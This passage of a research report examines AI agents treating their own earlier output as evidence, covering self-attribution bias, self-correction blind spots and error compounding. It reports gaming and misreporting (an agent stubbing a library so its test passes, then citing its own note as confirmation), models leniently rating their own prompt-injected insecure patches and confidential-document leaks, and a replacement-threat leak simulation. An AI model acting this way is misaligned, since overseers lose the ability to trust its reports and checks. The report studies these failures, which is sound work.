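# When an AI agent treats its own earlier output as evidence

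## What is a self-endorsement loop, and why is a second look by the same model weak evidence?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and acting on what they return. For example, a coding agent may read a file, edit it, run the program and then decide what to do about the error message. After a few dozen steps, much of the text in front of the model is its own plans, suggestions, tests, reviews and notes. In a self-endorsement loop, an agent's own output later counts as independent support for that output, or for acting on it. Researchers have named several narrower versions, but no established term covers every form, so this report uses "self-endorsement loop" for all of them.

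Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to extract dates from scanned invoices. The agent suggests a library, call it scandate, and writes from memory that it puts the day before the month, as European invoices do. Scandate actually puts the month first, so the agent's code relies on the wrong order. The agent also writes a test, but the test replaces the library with a stand-in that returns dates in the order the agent expects, so it passes. The agent saves a note, "scandate confirmed", and a week later, on another invoice project, cites the note as its reason for choosing scandate again. A colleague who reviews the choice finds a suggestion, some code, a passing test and a written confirmation. The agent never ran the library on a real invoice, so all four rest on the same faulty memory.

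The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, makes this easy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. It also enforces permissions. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only its context to go on, which is all the text the harness supplies for the next output. The harness usually lays this text out as a series of turns, each labeled as coming from the user, the assistant (the model) or a tool. The suggestion of scandate is in an assistant turn. The test result comes back in a tool turn, as would the contents of a file or a database's reply. Memory consists of notes that the harness stores outside the context and loads into a later one. When the harness loads the scandate note a week later, it does not load the conversation that produced it.

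In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) write an agent's memory step as m′ = L(m, a, o), where the new memory m′ depends on the old memory m, the action a that the agent has just taken and the observation o that followed. The agent's actions and observations enter the same store, and nothing in the store records which is which unless a designer adds labels.

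### Influence and support

An agent can reuse its own text without creating a self-endorsement loop. When it follows a plan it wrote three steps earlier, the plan influences what it does, as a plan should. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes influence from support: a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The problem starts when the agent, its harness or a person treats influence as support.

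In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe self-licensing, the closest published concept to the self-endorsement loop. Their main example is a "risk expert" tool that only calls another language model. The agent asks the tool about a task, the tool returns an opinion, and the harness records that opinion as an observation. By their definition, a step strengthens a claim only if it adds new observations or new rules of inference whose correctness someone has established externally. Passing an opinion through a tool adds neither. They therefore sort tools into observers (a sensor, a database query), computations that transform existing observations deterministically (sorting, filtering), and generators such as language models, whose output should never count as an observation.

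This scheme doesn't handle the scandate test well. Running a test is a deterministic computation, so sorting by type of tool would accept the result, even though a generator produced both the expected answer and the stand-in library. The scheme also needs to account for where the content came from.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower form, the "Self-Confirmation Trap", in which an agent makes an error during a task, endorses the error on reflection and stores it as a lesson. In the paper's illustration, the rules forbid customers to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay that way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent attributes the rejection to the order of its steps and saves the advice to reorder them and retry. This case is worse than scandate in one respect, because the agent received outside evidence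 and explained it away.

### Counting one check twice

Suppose a draft has a 0.7 probability of being right, and a second look passes 90% of right drafts and 40% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The second look passes 630 of the right drafts and 120 of the wrong ones, so 630 of the 750 that pass are right. Passing therefore raises the probability that a draft is right from 0.7 to 0.84.

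The same sum is easier to extend in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a right draft passes ÷ chance that a wrong draft passes)

The starting odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The fraction on the right, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25. The product is 5.25, and odds of 5.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 5.25 ÷ 6.25 = 0.84.

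The same formula applies to a second check, but both chances are now calculated for drafts that have already passed once. If the second check is independent of the first, the earlier pass doesn't change either chance, so the ratio is again 2.25 and the probability rises to 0.92. If the second check merely copies the first, every draft that passed once passes again, right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.84.

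Most real cases presumably fall between copying the first verdict and judging independently. If the second check copies the first 80% of the time and judges afresh otherwise, a right draft that has passed once passes again with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and a wrong one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The ratio is 1.11, so a second pass raises the probability that the draft is right from 0.84 to about 0.85.

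| Second check | Likelihood ratio of a second pass | Probability right after two passes | Share of wrong drafts caught, among those the first check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.25 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Copies the first 80% of the time | 1.11 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 0.84 | 0% |

A copied check does harm only when a team treats it as independent evidence and multiplies the odds that the draft is correct by 2.25, when the right factor is 1. The team then expects 8% of the drafts that pass both checks to be wrong, but 16% are. After a draft passes five checks, four of them copies, the team puts the probability that it is correct above 0.99, while the true probability is still 0.84.

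In this calculation, two reviews are independent if, among wrong drafts, approval by the first doesn't change the chance of approval by the second, and the same holds among right drafts. Running the second review in a new session with no trace of the first doesn't guarantee this. The second review may still repeat the first verdict, because the same model brings the same gaps to both.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the mistake in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A speaker is unsure when a train leaves and checks by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein answers that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". If nobody can test the remembered page for correctness, it cannot confirm the first memory, and the speaker might as well buy several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. Wittgenstein was writing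 about the idea of a private language, not the theory of evidence, but his newspaper example fits the arithmetic, including the middle row of the table. A second copy would expose a smudge or a printing fault in the first, but not a reporter's error.

Engineers who combine readings from many sensors call this problem data incest. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, apply the term to restaurant reviews. A diner posts a poor rating. A second diner reads it, is influenced by it and posts a poor rating too. The first diner returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another. The estimate of the restaurant's quality now counts the first diner's opinion twice, which makes the estimate biased and overconfident.

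*Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, reproduces the effect in a small simulation. One sensor sends its data directly to a central node and also to an intermediate node, which combines them with a second sensor's data and sends the result to the central node. The central node therefore receives the first sensor's information twice, as though it came from two sources. Deleting one link removes the problem. With both routes in place, the central node's estimates are less uncertain than those of a network without the duplicate route, although both networks start from the same measurements. The tutorial warns that a naive observer might mistake the smaller uncertainty for better performance.

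That fix requires knowing how the network is connected. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy likewise assume that whoever runs the network knows its structure, and even then exact removal works only for networks that meet a certain condition. An agent that reads "scandate confirmed" in its notes has no information about that structure.

### Three causes

A second look by the same model can repeat the first for at least three reasons, which have different remedies.

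A second look by the same model is weak evidence partly because the checker lacks the same knowledge that the writer lacked. If the model behind the scandate agent is asked in an empty session which order the library uses, it may well give the wrong order again, even though it can't see its earlier answer. The wrong drafts that pass the first check are largely those whose faults the model can't recognise, so they will pass the second as well. (In the extreme case, where the model misses exactly the same faults every time but still rejects a random tenth of right drafts, a second pass lowers the probability that a passing draft is right from 0.84 to 0.83.) For the same reason, agreement among many answers from one model can be weaker evidence than the number of answers suggests.

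A model may also be lenient with its own work. It could find the fault, and would find it in somebody else's work, but it judges more mildly when the work appears as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in several kinds of agent task. Leniency weakens the first check too. If it raises the share of wrong drafts that pass from 40% to 60%, and doesn't change the share of right drafts that pass, a single pass raises the probability that a draft is right from 0.7 to only 0.78. Presenting the work differently might reduce leniency, but it wouldn't help a model that doesn't know the order in which scandate puts its dates.

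The remaining cause is lost origin, which means that nobody can tell any more who made a claim or on what grounds. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) built 100 cases in which several web pages repeat a claim about something fictional, all tracing back to a single weak source. In one case, the founding date of an invented place, Veramoor, comes from an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, directly about the sourcing, it marked 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When they passed only its written summary to the next step, that judgement was lost, and 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. With GPT-4o's own label attached to the summary, the number fell to 3.

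The echoes in that experiment came from web pages, not the agent's own earlier output, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the loop as a whole. Also, not every model mistakes echoes for independent support. When all the pages had the same neutral wording and only the citations between them varied, three of the twelve models that Jiao and colleagues tested (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) sharply distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. Those models could see the citations, but such cues are often lost. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often drop the word "unverified" while keeping the claim it qualified.

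Routine context management can have the same effect. Long tasks overfill the context, and harnesses commonly respond by clearing old tool results. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for users of Anthropic's models, explains that clearing replaces the bulky result with a short placeholder and leaves the model's own reasoning untouched. The agent can fetch the result again, but unless it does, its context contains its conclusion without the evidence behind it.

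### Why agents reuse their own output

These risks don't justify barring agents from using their own notes. He's guide follows a research agent through eight review articles on organisms used in the study of ageing, about 330,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the agent establishes in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, at four to six months, it should be able to build on that finding in the next. Without notes, it would have to reread all eight articles. If a note names the article it came from, the agent can also go back to that article.

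Self-checks can still be useful. In the worked example, passing the first check raised the probability that the code was correct from 0.7 to 0.84, and failing it would have lowered the probability to 0.28, which is worth knowing before anyone merges the code. Any check that passes correct drafts more often than wrong ones provides some evidence about whether a draft is correct, just as a writer can find mistakes by rereading a page without consulting anyone. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition therefore seems too strict, because it implies that a model's review of a draft adds nothing if it brings in no new observation or validated rule. Their definition works better as a rule about what a harness may record as an observation than as a general account of evidence, and it is most accurate when many self-checks accumulate.

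The empirical record on unaided rereading is less encouraging than the example. Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that self-correction in reasoning tasks can be unreliable without external feedback. Such feedback can be much stronger evidence than a reread. Suppose the developer supplies one real invoice, dated 4 March, and the agent runs scandate on it. If this test passes 99% of correct drafts and 5% of wrong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 20, more than three fully independent reviews of the earlier kind would give together. It raises the probability that the draft is correct from 0.84 to 0.99.

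The trial is valuable evidence because its result does not depend on anything the agent wrote about the library. Anthropic draws a related distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Querying the database settles that, provided the booking system created the record. If the agent had typed "booked" into the table itself, reading the table back would be no better than reading the scandate note.

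## Does a model judge work more kindly when it appears as its own?

Suppose the developer has no real invoice available and ends the session by asking the agent whether its date-extraction code is correct. The code is in an assistant turn above the question. If the developer instead pasted the same code into a new session and asked there, it would be in a user turn. A model that judged only the code should give the same verdict either way, but Khullar and colleagues found that models often don't. They tend to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the layout of the conversation implies that they took it themselves, a tendency called self-attribution bias.

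### The same patch in three places

The experiments compare three placements of an action. In the baseline, it appears in a user turn of a new conversation, usually with no stated author. In the same-turn format, the model writes code and rates it within one response. In the previous-turn format, the code is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. Khullar and colleagues ran ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The most capable were 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

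For code correctness, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues that come with tests. They chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches (proposed code changes) would be common. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness out of 10, and the official tests then determined whether the patch worked.

For code risk, the researchers hid comments in the source files that seemed to come from a maintainer and invited insecure code, a trick known as prompt injection. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, so a good reviewer should have objected to every one. For computer use, they wrote 200 scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and also used an existing simulation in which an assistant threatened with replacement can forward confidential documents.

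The clearest result comes from code correctness, where tests determine whether a patch is correct. The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the patch came in a fresh user turn. When the patch appeared as the model's own, AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format.

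The AUROC fell because failing patches gained more points than passing ones. If every patch had gained two points, their order, and so the AUROC, would have stayed the same, and a team could have compensated by raising its pass mark by two points. Instead, the bias is largest for the work that most needs a critical reader, so changing the pass mark can't fully correct it.

In one code-risk setting, the model was also five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a hidden instruction when the patch appeared as its own work. If a reviewer who approves 90% of safe patches began approving 50% of insecure ones instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall from 9 to 1.8, making it weaker evidence that a patch is safe.

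In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite shift also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

All the models showed the bias in some settings, but not in all. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks. They did not test sessions with many turns or sessions in which the harness had compressed the earlier conversation, though both are normal for a working agent.

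### Telling a model that it wrote the code

Telling a model that it wrote a patch doesn't seem to be enough to make it rate the patch more kindly. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user turn and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared only when the model rated a patch that it had actually generated, in the place where its own output normally appears. A team that deletes "your patch" from a review prompt but still asks the question as a follow-up has therefore probably changed the ratings very little.

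*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study, seems to contradict this. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since no model had written the sentences, the judges could not use prose style to identify who had made a selection. Each selection was labeled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The "your own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and it made no measurable difference who had actually made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label, but the labels affected them differently. Compared with its unlabeled ratings, Claude Opus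 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, using a ten-point scale, the label changed the overall score by only about 0.2 points, which would fit within the half-point spread in the code experiment. It also slightly lowered the feasibility score, so the label doesn't always raise scores. The shift in the story task was larger, equivalent to about 0.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. But nobody can check whether a set of story ingredients is correct, and a judge with little else to go on may rely more on a label. Chae and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds for tasks with a verifiable answer. For code, the evidence so far suggests that the main concerns are where the work appears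 in the conversation and who generated it.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Teams usually test a model on a stored set of patches with known faults before trusting it to review code. This test is off-policy, meaning the model judges fixed material from elsewhere. An agent reviewing its own work is on-policy, because it judges what it has just produced.

Khullar and colleagues found that, across pairs of models, inflated ratings were concentrated where the writer and rater were the same model. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. A team that saw only this result would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh session, and would discover the loss of accuracy on a model's own patches only in use, if at all. The wording of the follow-up question does not by itself explain the inflation,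 because the same wording was used for another model's patches, where the inflation was often weak or absent.

One possible reason is that models can sometimes tell when they didn't write the words in their turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. They then inserted text into the model's turn arguing for the option it normally rejected, and asked the model whether it had written that text. Claude Opus 4.5 spotted 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and raised no false alarms. It often returned to its usual preference without mentioning the insertion.

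This doesn't establish that recognition causes the leniency. When the researchers replaced a turn in a conversation and only asked models to continue, the models almost never objected to the replacement. Their answers about authorship also depended on superficial cues, such as hidden formatting tags and whether the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding session it saw, including most of its own successful ones. So a model's statement about who wrote a patch doesn't reliably predict how it will treat the patch.

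The bias can persist even with fixed material. None of the models had generated the actions in the 200 computer-use scenarios, yet ratings still shifted noticeably when an action appeared as the model's own. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essays appeared as their own. Gemma 3 was harsher by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was milder by 0.74. A test on stored examples can therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong. A better test would have each model review patches it has just written, in the same format the finished product will use.

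### When the model's own answer really is better

Self-attribution bias is easily confused with self-preference, an older finding that models rate their own outputs above texts by other models or people, even when human annotators consider them equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own output. Self-preference is measured by comparing different texts, so a difference in quality or style can produce it. The experiments on self-attribution bias keep the text the same and change only where it appears.

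A strong model may also prefer its own answer simply because it is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers could be checked. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

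The same model's judgments look much worse on the problems it got wrong. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. This doesn't necessarily show favouritism, because a model that has made a mistake in a calculation will tend to find the mistaken result convincing, whoever presents it. To establish favouritism, a researcher has to show that somebody else's wrong answer would have convinced the model less easily.

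*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer put in its place. Authorship could explain only the difference between the two rates. Across four earlier experiments that the paper reproduced, the judge's difficulty with the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to favour its own wrong answers with a probability of 33.5%, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more. Some bias remained after this correction. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B kept about half of its original self-preference.

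Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models when they removed the labels. Seven of their ten judges gave higher average scores to their own story selections. The largest gap, more than a point, was Kimi K2.6's, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. The average preference for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003 points.

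When a judge doesn't know whose work it sees, much of what looks like favouritism comes from the work being better or from the judge making the same mistake. Those shared mistakes still matter for a self-endorsement loop, because an agent that picks its own wrong answer 86% of the time will let most of its errors through, whether the cause is favouritism or ignorance.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

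An error can survive because a model rates it leniently or because the model doesn't correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate errors a model can't fix from those it can fix but doesn't, by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer appears in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In the simplest example, the planted answer gives 1 + 1 as 3. The model objects and explains that the sum is 2 when the user makes the mistake, but ends the answer without comment when the mistake is in its own turn.

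The self-correction blind spot is the share of correcting ability that is lost between the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of school math problems correctly when the planted error was in the user's message, and 65.5% when the error was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot on those problems, meaning the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%.

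Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without an extended reasoning phase on three sets of problems and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Few closed models let outsiders write into the assistant's turn, but two that did showed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions, where it corrected almost every error in the user's turn but only 43% of those in its own.

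When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error and had the model continue from there, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Problems | Error in the assistant's turn | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics, planted reasoning error | 18% | 80% | 88% |
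| Harder mathematics, errors from real model output | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The models evidently knew enough to correct many of these errors. It is less clear whether the blind spot depends on who appears to have written the error. A model can correct a user's error in its reply, but to correct an error in its own turn, it has to interrupt an answer that may already look finished. "Wait" gives it an opening to do so without changing who seems to have written the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits his claim to "conversational role".

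Nearly all of the evidence above comes from errors that somebody else inserted into the model's turn, so 64.5% is not an estimate of how many of its own mistakes a model overlooks. To test real mistakes, Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left in their finished answers. Accuracy in the assistant's turn is zero for these errors because the collection excludes any that the model corrected. The formula would therefore give a blind spot of 100% even if a model corrected only one in a thousand of them when they appeared in a user's message. Tsui instead reported the share of errors each model corrected in a user's message, which was between 4.3% and 10.8%.

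He treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the corrections may be luck, because a second attempt can succeed by chance. Around nine in ten of the errors still went uncorrected when moved to the user's turn, so for these small models, missing knowledge probably matters more than where the error appears. Larger models might do better, but this test did not include any.

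### Whether reasoning or training helps

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which seems to help with the blind spot. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they corrected planted errors in their own turn slightly more often than errors from a user.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about the insecure patches. Where it did weaken the bias, they suspect it did so by making the conversation look less like one the model had produced itself. The evidence on self-preference is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after long reasoning, but Roytburg and colleagues, who compared each judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, found only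 limited evidence of an improvement.

These findings are compatible, because correcting an answer and grading it are different tasks. A reasoning model can revise a step before it answers. When it grades the answer afterwards, the errors left are the ones its reasoning failed to remove. A team that switches to a reasoning model may therefore get better patches without getting a stricter reviewer of the bad ones.

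Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in the examples used to train models to answer. In several widely used collections of polished answers, the typical example contained none. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 examples generated by a reasoning model reduced its blind spot by 76%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the retrained model also became worse at correcting users' errors, with its accuracy on school mathematics falling from 65% to 56%. Its accuracy at correcting errors in its own turn still rose from 2% to 36%.

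That gain is again on planted errors, and it may not fully carry over to a model's own mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models improved little, even on simple tasks, because their own mistakes differed from the artificial ones. Sometimes a model noticed its mistake and then repeated it. Tsui's training examples contained corrections that reasoning models had made while working, which may be better material, but he did not report how often the retrained model caught its own mistakes.

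### Rereading without outside feedback

Researchers had doubts about self-correction before anyone measured these biases. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), found that models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying to could make the answers worse. It also reports that Kamoi and colleagues, in a 2024 survey, found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

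Researchers in such studies usually asked the model, in a follow-up turn, to review what it had just written. That is very close to the previous-turn format in which Khullar and colleagues later found inflated ratings. Some of the early failures may therefore reflect where the answer appeared in the conversation rather than what the model could detect, and a review in a fresh context would avoid that part of the problem. It is hard to say how large that part was, but if Tsui's three small models are any guide, moving the answer would have fixed only a minority of the errors.

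Models sometimes correct themselves without being asked to review their work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupts one step in a chain of reasoning and makes the model continue from there. The model explicitly fixed the error in 27% of the continuations. That rate is far too low to rely on, but it undercounts recoveries because a model can also reach the right answer by silently ignoring the corrupted step.

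More capable models may not outgrow the problem. They make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make may be harder for them to see. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. He argues that weaker models make more shallow errors, which a second look can catch, while a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. The study covered only a few models, all of them old by the standards of late 2026, so this is more a hypothesis than a trend. Still, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), an October study of six frontier models on a different question, describes self-correction without outside feedback as limited and cites Li's result as one reason.

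## Do mistakes early in a task make later mistakes more likely?

A mistake that an agent doesn't correct stays in its context, and every later step starts from that context. The best-known argument about long tasks leaves this out and assumes the same error rate at every step. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, its chance of finishing T steps without a mistake is (1 − e)^T. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

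Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, popularized the argument that errors compound exponentially as an objection to language models, treating each token as a step. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and every error is permanent. The algebra is correct, so any objection must be to the assumptions.

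By the same formula, an agent has an even chance of a flawless run over about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. A rise in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% may look like a plateau, but it would let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

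### Where the assumptions fail

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that the error rate is constant. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant text, and argue that the rest become easier to predict as the context grows. If only 9 tokens in 100 had a 1% chance of being wrong and the others had none, a 100-token answer would be right 91% of the time. Their model combines other researchers' findings, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

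Recovery makes a larger difference on long tasks. Suppose an agent that has gone wrong has a 5% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the damage. Its chance of being on track is then about 83% after both 100 steps and 1,000 steps, because new mistakes and repairs balance out.

Errors may also not be independent, and one mistake can make others more likely. If the first mistake raises the error rate from 1% to 5% per step, the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. The chance of a flawless run is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after the first mistake. Mistakes that cause further mistakes therefore matter most in tasks where an agent can still succeed after an error, a possibility the simple formula excludes.

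Plotting agents' success rates against task length can't show which of these effects is stronger. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents face a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls during a task. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same success curve can arise when the risk within each task is constant or even rising. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the less risky kind, so the curve flattens as it would if the risk fell during each task.

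Zhao also asked two open reasoning models to do the same task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which both versions shared. Most of that drop seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt, not from earlier mistakes. A test of whether earlier mistakes cause later ones must therefore hold length constant.

### Planted mistakes in a running total

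Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's value to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct answers are 88 and 57.

The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to be free of mistakes after 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already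 wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the decline in accuracy on individual turns.

One experiment separated the effect of mistakes from the effect of length by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varying the share that were wrong. When every earlier answer was right, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from the longer context. Any further fall at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rose had to come from the wrong answers, because the length hadn't changed. Accuracy fell for both reasons. The second effect is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes because its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

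Larger models lost less accuracy as the task grew longer. With an error-free history, three open models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this drop is a side effect of training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Larger models may also be better at picking up that pattern.

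Reasoning removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Other remedies did less:

- Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers had them work step by step without such training.
- Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new mistakes while checking.
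- Deleting older turns from the context helped, but this suits only tasks in which the next step depends on little besides the latest state.

The reasoning models' written thoughts did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. A model that ignores its earlier answers in this task loses little information, because the user's turns still contain every word needed to work out the total. But if an agent has edited the wrong file, ignoring what it wrote doesn't undo the edit.

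For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are judgments about what the failures resembled, so unlike the tests with planted errors, they don't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

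Planted mistakes also make newer models less accurate, at least when the user asks the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro conversations in which the assistant had already answered wrongly. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on spatial reasoning. Gemini's accuracy on spatial reasoning fell even though it could reason, within a limited budget, before it answered, so reasoning doesn't always prevent the drop.

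Models may make many later mistakes by copying earlier ones. Nam and colleagues gave seven small open models four-option science questions in conversations where the same wrong answer had been planted ten times. Depending on the model, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers that followed matched the planted one, compared with about a third if the models had picked wrong answers at random. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) similarly reports that agents built on small models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, and that the presence of the call's text in the context accounted for 83% of the effect. To reduce this kind of repetition, a harness could leave out the text of the failed call and keep the explanation of what went wrong.

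### A class that didn't exist

An agent can also invent a fact and then make every later finding fit it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of this, in which a model makes one false claim and then further false claims consistent with it. Surge AI, a training-data company, gives a detailed example from a coding agent.

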